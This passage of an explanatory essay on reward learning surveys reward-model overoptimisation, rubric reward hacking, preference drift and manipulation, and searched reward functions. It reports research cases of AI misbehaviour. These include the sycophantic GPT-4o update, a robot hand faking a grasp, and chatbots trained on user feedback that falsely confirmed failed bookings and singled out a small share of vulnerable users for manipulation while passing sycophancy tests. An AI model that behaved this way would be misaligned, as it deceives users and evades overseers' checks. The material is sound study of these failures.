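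Continued feedback keeps changing the reward function, so an agent's value estimates can become outdated. The researchers chose learning algorithms that tolerate changing rewards, and adjusted one of them to make sure it explored enough. They also requested comparisons less often as training went on, halving the rate each time the number of steps doubled. That schedule suits an agent whose behaviour settles down, but an agent that discovers a new behaviour late in training will get little feedback on it.

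### Measuring how far a reward model can be trusted

Language models exploit reward models too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologise so often that training collapsed. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, which means raising the predicted reward past the point where real quality starts to fall.

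*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimisation. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the responses.

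They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. To calculate it, take the responses the new policy gives, work out how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms. For best-of-n this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is

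R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how much each bit of optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat up the benefit. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these results:

| Distance d | Responses to choose from | Gain in gold score |
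|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5, where the slope 1 − 0.4d is zero, and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, or a distance of about 3.2. The last two rows are beyond that distance, so they are extrapolation. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. The two methods can't be compared at equal distances, though, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

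Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Pan's larger networks had often exploited their rewards more, and Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, which is thin evidence for a general rule. They also warn that their laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

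They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits those methods too.

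### Penalties and ensembles

The usual precaution is a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. For each response the agent receives

predicted reward − λ log(π/π₀)

where π is the chance that the current policy gives this response, π₀ is the chance that the starting policy would have given it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times likelier costs 2.3λ. The penalty makes no distinction between good and bad changes, so it also holds back improvements people would welcome.

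Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. It changed how far the policy went, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They add that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a designer still has to know where to stop, and can't tell from the proxy score because it keeps rising.

A weak KL penalty may have almost no effect. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set λ to 0.0001, which subtracts an average of only 0.02 points from the reward of a policy at a KL divergence of 200. After a single round of training, the quality of their policies collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200.

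Another precaution is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the designer combines. Christiano and colleagues averaged three. A more cautious designer can use the lowest score, much as the robot in Lavaland planned for the worst set of weights, so that a response has to score well with every model. When Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds of training, the average did no better than the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked substantially better. Using an ensemble increases the computing and memory needed to train the policy, because every model has to score every response. An ensemble also can't correct a gap that its members share. If none of them was trained on three-page answers, they may all overrate one.

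### Fresh comparisons in rounds

Penalties and ensembles make better use of old judgements. A designer can instead collect new ones by training in rounds, asking people to compare the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model each time. In the best-of-n example, a single round that goes to d = 5 gains nothing, but two rounds of d = 2.5 would gain 1.25 each if the second starts where the first stopped and its reward model is equally good.

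Gao and colleagues did this calculation for reinforcement learning. Splitting a distance d into k equal rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the rounds add βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to eight adds only another 0.7βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up.

Wolf and colleagues then ran four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, and better than using only the newest, even though the older comparisons came from policies no longer in use. Training the reward model therefore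 takes more computation with every round.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, because long training had made their responses so uniform that they explored too little to benefit from it. The main problem was now the policy's persistence in its earlier behaviour rather than a wrong reward, much as with the agent that kept returning to the empty food square. Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from the last, which evidently requires stopping each one before it does much damage.

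Simply buying more comparisons of the original model's responses brings slow progress. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the designer allows, σ is how much responses vary in quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Tests of the bound used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The bound also implies that K should grow slowly with the data, by about 0.7 each time the number of comparisons doubles.

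All these comparisons came from a fixed model, so they didn't change as the policy learned. Comparisons of the current policy's responses may be more useful, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case for future work. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data may not lead standard training to the best policy, because the data come from the starting model's responses. It reweights the old comparisons towards responses the current policy tends to give, which produced a higher final reward without new labels. But reweighting can't help with kinds of response missing from the old data.

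Another approach, from the group that reported the apologetic policy, is to give the reward model information about the policy's changing internal states. This may help detect that the policy is exploiting something, but it doesn't provide information about what people would think of behaviour they have never seen.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

Much recent work replaces a single score with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions side effects". A *judge*, usually another language model, checks how well a response meets the criteria, and the reward is based on the result. A fixed rubric can become less useful over time, because once nearly every response meets nearly every criterion, the scores no longer separate good responses from better ones.

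Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found that rubrics can become worse at distinguishing between a model's responses even when the rubrics keep changing. They first trained a model on a fixed schedule that alternated between improving its responses and improving its rubrics. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of prompts produced responses with identical scores, which gave the model nothing to learn from on those prompts. By step 1,000, the share had risen to 44%.

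RACE switches to improving the rubrics when too many responses tie at high scores, and returns to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. Ties stayed at about 24% late in training. Across eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge, RACE averaged 73.0, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.0 for unchanging rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

RACE uses no human labels during training. One model writes both the responses and the rubrics, and a small judge with fixed parameters applies the rubrics. To train the rubric writer, the system stores pairs of responses that an old rubric barely separated, and rewards a new rubric for separating them more widely in the same order. For example, if the old scores were 0.80 and 0.78, a new rubric that widens the gap to 0.05 earns the full reward of 1, and one that reverses the order with a gap of 0.05 earns −1.

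If people would have preferred the second response, RACE rewards the rubric writer for favouring the wrong response more clearly. The stored pairs are also those whose order is least reliable. When two scores are equal, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which response counts as better, and RACE rewards the new rubric for supporting that choice. The frozen judge and the stored order keep new rubrics consistent with old ones, but not necessarily with human judgement.

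Some evidence suggests that RACE didn't drift far. The benchmark questions mostly have correct answers that don't depend on the judge. RACE's rubrics were also better than those from the fixed schedule at identifying good responses on two separate tests, including when a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, applied them. But the policy received only 500 updates, and developers need rubrics most for open-ended work, where there is no answer key to reveal drift.

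*EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric generator and the policy against each other at every training step, and claims that this supplies an informative signal "even without external supervision". But an informative signal isn't necessarily correct. For example, a rubric that rewarded rhyming would separate responses very well, even if rhyming were irrelevant to the task.

*MetaRubric* (2026) stays closer to the designer's intentions. It revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors but preserves what the initial rubric was meant to require. However, it may not add anything the designer forgot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much an omission can matter. Training raised a policy's rubric score even when a strong judge applied the criteria, but similarly strong judges without the rubric preferred the original model's responses. The rubric rewarded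 complete coverage more directly than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

Developers can check for such drift during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family grades the policy every 20 steps alongside the training judge. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise recommends watching for unusually high rewards with weak independent support. A second judge won't reveal a weakness that both share, such as a bias toward long answers, so people still have to read some of the responses.

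### A robot in changed lighting

*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026), a robotics project, has a stricter rule about which labels may train the reward model. Its robot arms learn tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and stowing a box of medicine. A classifier takes camera images as input and gives a reward of 1 when the task appears complete.

When the lighting changes, a classifier trained in the old light may misjudge success, making the reward wrong even though the designer's goal is the same. The policy also receives unfamiliar images and might fail even with a perfect reward. EvoHIL handles these problems separately. It updates the classifier while the robot is learning, then retrains the policy on recorded movements with images relit by a separate program.

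In EvoHIL, the robot gets its reward if a human operator confirms success or if the classifier is more than 95% confident of success for two frames in a row. But only the operator's confirmations count as successes when the classifier learns. Frames that only the classifier marked as successes enter its training data as provisional failures, so its false positives can't reinforce themselves. If the cleaning robot's reward model labelled its own clips and already overrated digging up the potted plant, training on those labels would strengthen the error. Under EvoHIL's rule, a clip of the digging would count as a failure unless the owner approved it.

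Two further safeguards slow the updates. A new classifier must reach a balanced accuracy of 92% on held-out examples, and the deployed classifier then moves only a tenth of the way towards it. Rewards the robot has already received stay unchanged.

The scene changed twice during training on each of two tasks, pushing candy and stowing a box. By the end, the updated classifier matched the operator's labels about 96% of the time on the candy task and 91% on the box task. A fixed classifier matched them 46% and 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In substantially changed lighting, robots with the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts on the candy task and 73% on the box task, compared with 70% and 47% without the updating classifier.

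Each agreement curve comes from one training run, and the scoring frames weren't kept separate from the training frames. Zhang and colleagues stress that they measured agreement with the operator's confirmations, not accuracy at recognising success. The two can differ because an unconfirmed success counts as a failure. Suppose the operator confirms 80% of successes in bright light but only 40% in dim light. An image with a 90% chance of showing a success will then get a positive label 72% of the time in bright light and 36% in dim light, so the classifier learns to treat dim light as a sign of failure. The researchers accept some bias towards predicting failure because a false success ends the attempt and teaches the policy the wrong lesson.

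EvoHIL's classifier stays tied to human judgement because people keep supplying positive labels from the robot's current situations. RACE has no such source, so someone outside the system has to check whether its standards still make sense. Even a steady supply of human labels ties the reward only to what people can see and what they want when they answer. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from the same people and camera angle would still have favoured the fake grasp.

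## People whose preferences change

The operator in EvoHIL wanted the same thing in dim light as in bright light, so new labels were enough to repair the classifier. The cleaning robot's owner took a night job and began to want quiet. This case is harder because judgements from before the change no longer match what the owner wants.

A new job, a news story or a change in who answers the questions can alter preferences without the agent's involvement. But an agent that talks to people or chooses what they read can also alter their preferences, and it then learns from judgements that its own behaviour has shaped.

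### Giving older comparisons less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) deals with preferences that drift for outside reasons. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The reward for a response is τ log(π/π₀), where τ is a constant and the logarithm is the one in the KL penalty. Training raises this quantity for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Every comparison counts equally, so when people change their minds, the method treats the conflict between old and new answers as noise.

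Their non-stationary version, NS-DPO, instead minimises

−Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(h)

Here h is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and σ(h) is the predicted chance that people have that preference, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. People made the comparison in period t, and T is the current period. The factor γ reduces the weight of older comparisons, unlike the γ in Q-learning, which discounts future rewards. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 periods.

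Suppose a developer has the same number of comparisons from each of 100 periods, and people changed their minds 20 periods ago. With this discount, the 20% of comparisons that reflect the new preferences carry 65% of the weight. If the change came 50 periods ago, half of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, and they carry 93% of the weight.

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their tests. In one, they labelled 10,000 pairs of responses, using one reward model's preferences for the early periods and another's for the later ones. They then measured how often a trained language model ranked new pairs the same way as the later reward model. When the change was large and recent, NS-DPO beat methods that ignore dates by as much as 20%. In another test, opinions on global issues drifted gradually from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO ranked more than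 60% of pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the standard methods and 50% for guessing. It also did as well as the standard method when preferences didn't change.

The discount has to suit the speed of the drift. In a third test, the researchers calculated it from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The exact discount may not matter much, since in a simpler simulation any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%. Drift also makes data less useful. For a simplified class of policies, the researchers prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the usual fixed-preference bounds, which shrink with the square root.

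NS-DPO weights each comparison only by its date, so it can't distinguish growth from manipulation. Some people may have liked flattering replies a year ago and now prefer frank ones because they have learned how often the flattery misled them. Others may have liked frank replies and now prefer flattery because a chatbot has flattered them every day for a year. In both cases, the newer answers contradict the older ones, and NS-DPO gives the newer ones more weight. In the second case, this discounts the only record of what people wanted before the chatbot influenced them.

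### Preferences as part of the state

The cleaning robot's "quiet" button made the owner's wish part of the state, and the robot's behaviour could affect whether the owner pressed it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general description of such situations, called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP).

A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has states S and actions A, like an ordinary Markov decision process, and adds a set Θ of *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes everything about a person that affects how they judge an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the external state. Each cognitive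 state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

R_θ also rates actions taken while the person is in some other cognitive state. For example, a person can have firm views while sober about what a friend should do with their car keys when they are drunk. Once drunk, they may rate the same action differently, and the definition doesn't determine which rating counts. This doesn't matter if a single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a process *normatively ambiguous* if no such policy exists.

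### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, such as a day, a recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original self. The original Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, even on days when he would believe them. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more.

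The totals over ten days depend on which Bob judges them:

| Whose judgement counts | Do nothing every day | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

The best policy by Bob's earlier preferences is to do nothing. The best policy by his current preferences is to convert him, which loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Converting him needs at least three days to come out ahead, because after two days it totals 0 points and leaving him alone totals 20. By his final preferences, converting him is better after one day, because the converted Bob approves of what the system did to him and gives it 100 points instead of 10.

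How safe it is to judge by Bob's earlier preferences depends on when the system starts interacting with him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob, still a conspiracy theorist, will ask for more of the same.

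Adding up the daily ratings assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted Bob. This weakens the defence of the daily judgement that Bob really is content on nine days out of ten. If the original Bob had known how the system would use his ratings, he could have rated the first exposure at −1,000, lowering the total for converting him to −100. The converted Bob could then give 200 points a day and raise the total to 800 again, and this escalation has no obvious stopping point.

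### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an agent and find fault with all of them. A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows different faults than Bob's example does. In this example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue it by himself, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he became a poet he would hate it.

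| Objective | Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert | Encourage |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the agent doesn't alter their course | Leave alone | Leave alone |
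| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version, compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human comparisons is closer to the final-reward objective, since people judge a response after it has affected them. A response can therefore score well by flattering them or hiding something from them. The final-reward objective permits even more influence than the real-time one, because it doesn't take into account what people wanted beforehand.

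Derek's case is a problem for the idea that an agent has no reason to change people if it ignores their later preferences. His initial preferences favour poetry, so the assistant keeps encouraging him even though he rates every step of his new life at −10. The natural-shifts objective gives the same result because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. This objective allows only for growth that would have happened anyway, so a tutor or therapist gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences.

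A myopic agent leaves Bob alone because converting him loses 100 points on the first day. But it will show people clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. An agent with a longer horizon takes that later loss into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also gives the agent time to gain more from changing someone like Bob than it loses at first. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than any policy could earn from the unchanged one, changing the person earns more real-time reward over a long enough period.

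The constrained objective forbids any influence on preferences, and in most of the paper's examples this leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is less strict. The agent may influence a person if every version of that person rates the result at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the agent must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his original self gives it the highest possible total reward.

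In another example, a man drinks too little water, and an assistant can make him drink more by increasing his anxiety about dehydration. ParetoUD permits this because every version of him accepts the result. Carroll and colleagues mark the case as hard to assess, and people could reasonably object to using anxiety this way even if they liked the outcome.

It is also unclear what inaction means for a system that always has to show something. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat recommending ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

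A designer who picks one version of a person to privilege avoids all these rules but has to justify the choice, and picking the ambitious Derek still makes him miserable. Son and colleagues compare NS-DPO to this objective and to the initial-reward objective. NS-DPO privileges the preferences people have at the time of training, so they later use a model fitted to what they wanted in the past.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

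On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of two explanations. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated their effects,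 so the new ratings may not be the whole cause.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings rewarded flattery.

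OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version of the model. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and said that behavioural problems could now block a release even when the measurements looked good.

OpenAI had already given a shorter explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that users later regret, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. It wouldn't help with changes that users come to endorse, because the converted Bob would report high long-term satisfaction.

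Neither account shows that the update changed anyone's preferences. Much of the problem may have been an ordinary flaw in a proxy reward that favoured agreement, which many users already liked.

### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to earn the approval of users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, received positive or negative feedback, and learned from the conversations rated best and worst. The model had already been through ordinary safety training and at first behaved almost entirely without problems, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

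In one setting, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them. In another, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. These results involve flattery and false beliefs more than changed preferences.

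In a third setting, which is closer to Bob's situation, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, because they wrote the good experience into the simulation.

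The researchers also varied how many users in the therapy-style conversations would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of those users. They were fairly easy for the model to recognise, because the background the researchers supplied implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users might give subtler clues, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations would have more of them.

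Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after its withdrawal could therefore miss behaviour that the model shows only to certain users.

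### Does an agent need a fixed principle?

Carroll and colleagues give a strong argument that we can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are legitimate. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she feels energised, is glad it nudged her, and wants it to do so whenever she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 while she is tired, −100 and 100 once she is energised. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if it lets the trainer nudge Diana, it also lets the recommendation system convert Bob.

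Many people would want to treat them differently, which requires an outside standard. One proposal, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But nobody can make Diana know more and think faster and then ask her what she wants. A designer who guesses her answer may also be paternalistic, since Diana might have good reasons for staying on the couch.

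Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct answer exists, and they don't think useful assistance has to wait for one. People regularly help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes count. Societies also combine the preferences of many voters despite proofs that no method is ideal. Designers could likewise aim for compromises that most people find acceptable. This may be easy for a single product; for example, the makers of an exercise app can decide to let it nudge users.

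This is much harder for a social media system, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. Nobody can decide each of those cases in advance, so the designer needs a general rule, even if it is rough.

People could also state which changes they would welcome, though the DR-MDP doesn't yet let them do so explicitly. Diana, for example, could ask her trainer to push her when she is tired. But in another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Although her first instruction stated directly which change she didn't want, the assistant still has to decide which instruction to obey.

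A complete theory of legitimate preference change is probably unnecessary, but Williams's booking assistant suggests that an agent needs at least some rules that users' approval can't override. A ban on lying would rule out that assistant's false confirmations, no matter how highly users rated them. It wouldn't settle what to do about Alice's fast food or Diana's workout, because an assistant could be honest in both cases.

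## Reward functions found by evolution and search

A designer can also have a computer search for a reward function, instead of writing one or teaching it through human judgements. The computer tries many candidates, lets an agent spend a whole simulated lifetime learning from each, and keeps the candidates whose agents did best. Dubey and colleagues chose the weights for their food-seeking agents this way. Natural selection does something similar with animals, because those whose pleasures and pains led to useful behaviour left more offspring.

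An agent's learned values change during its lifetime, while the reward function normally changes only between lifetimes. So it matters a great deal whether the world changes within a lifetime or from one lifetime to the next.

### Judging a reward function by the lifetimes it produces

Singh and colleagues made this idea precise in their *optimal reward framework*. It starts with an agent A, including its learning algorithm, and a set R of reward functions the agent could learn from. P is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might face. The fitness function F gives a single score to h, the complete history of one lifetime. The optimal reward function is

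r\* = argmax_{r∈R} E_{e∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),e⟩} [F(h)]

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. Put the agent in environment e, let it learn from reward function r until its life ends, and score the history. Average the scores over many such lives, because chance affects what an agent learns, and then over the environments. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average. (In Marklund's theorem, r\* was the designer's true reward. Here it is the best reward to learn from, and F represents what the designer wants.)

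One candidate in R rewards the agent for each increase in fitness as it happens. If fitness is the number of offspring, this *fitness-based reward* is one point per birth. Because R includes this reward, the optimal reward function does at least as well on average by definition. The experiments therefore have to show whether some other reward in R does better, and why.

The fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent that lived forever in a stationary environment and had a learning algorithm sure to find the best policy. Real agents die before they have learned everything, and they often can't observe what they need to know. Singh and colleagues argue that rewards for things like curiosity largely compensate for such limitations. A reward function is therefore optimal only for a particular learner and range of environments.

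### Two boxes in a grid

In their first experiment, the agent lives in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. Two boxes stand in two of the four corners, in one of six possible arrangements, and stay there for the agent's whole life. The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, at which point the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step.

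Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. It is hungry the rest of the time. The agent uses ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and takes some random actions.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes. They tried several step sizes and exploration rates for each function and kept the best result. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness until the second half of its life.

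In both versions, agents with the best reward function ate more than agents with the best fitness-based reward. The comparison was fairer than the one in the food grid, where the plain task reward lacked the benefit of optimistic starting estimates. Here, the best fitness-based reward had that benefit because it was slightly negative for every hungry step. A version that gave zero for hungry steps did much worse.

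### Why half-open boxes earn more

These are the rewards the search selected:

| Agent and boxes | Best, food throughout | Fitness-based, food throughout | Best, food late | Fitness-based, food late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
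| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food appears only in the second half of an agent's life, the best reward function gives a hungry agent −0.01 while a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise. This difference of 0.04 is small compared with the reward for a meal, but it is the only variation in reward during the first half.

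Under the fitness-based reward, every step in that half earns −0.01, whatever the agent does. If this went on forever, every policy would have a value of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. The agent's estimates all fall towards −1, so it has no reason to prefer walking to a box over bumping into a wall. Its optimistic initial estimates make it explore for a while, but this effect wears off before there is anything to find.

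Under the best reward function, an agent that never opens a box has a value of −5. If it opens one every ten steps, it gains 0.04 each time, which raises the value to about −4.6. The agent therefore learns where its boxes are and how to reach and open them. When food appears at step 10,000, the agent only has to learn to eat after opening a box. An agent choosing at random among its six actions in front of a closed box has a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and then eating.

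The best reward functions found by the search also give more reward for a meal when the other box is open, although the meal counts the same towards fitness either way. This encourages agents to alternate between the boxes. Alternating yields more food than waiting because an open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box until it closed.

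In Van Roy's three-state example, rewarding a step on the way to the goal made the agent stay in the intermediate state forever. Some of the 54,000 candidate reward functions had a similar effect. Their agents kept both boxes open more often than the best agents did, but didn't take the time to eat. The search rejected these reward functions because it scored candidates by how many meals their agents ate.

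A standard textbook by Sutton and Barto advises designers to use the reward to express what they want a robot to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues consider this good advice for anyone who writes rewards by intuition. Their own rewards contain information about how to get food, but they found the sizes of those rewards through an extensive search that few designers could match by guessing.

### What to fix and what to leave to learning

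In all six environments, the agent must open a box to eat. The boxes' locations vary between environments but stay fixed within a life. Singh and colleagues conclude that primary reward should capture what is constant across environments, while learned values capture what is particular to one. The reward function makes opening boxes worthwhile, and the agent's Q-values encode the route to the two corners where its boxes are.

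The experiment illustrates this division more than it tests it, because the researchers excluded location from the candidate reward functions. The search could not have produced a reward for visiting the north-east corner, for example. Such a reward would have been a poor choice anyway, since each corner has a box in only three of the six arrangements, so the reward would mislead the agent in half of its possible lives.

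The cleaning robot's owner faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If dirt moves between rooms but always has to go into the bin, a reward for being in the bedroom would soon be out of date, but a reward for switching on the suction over a dirty patch might help in every flat.

The extra reward for opening boxes also has to last. A *shaping reward* is a bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged. It has the same effect as giving the agent different starting estimates, which it gradually unlearns. In the version with late food, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. The reward that the search found does not fade, because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

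### The agent that ate one worm

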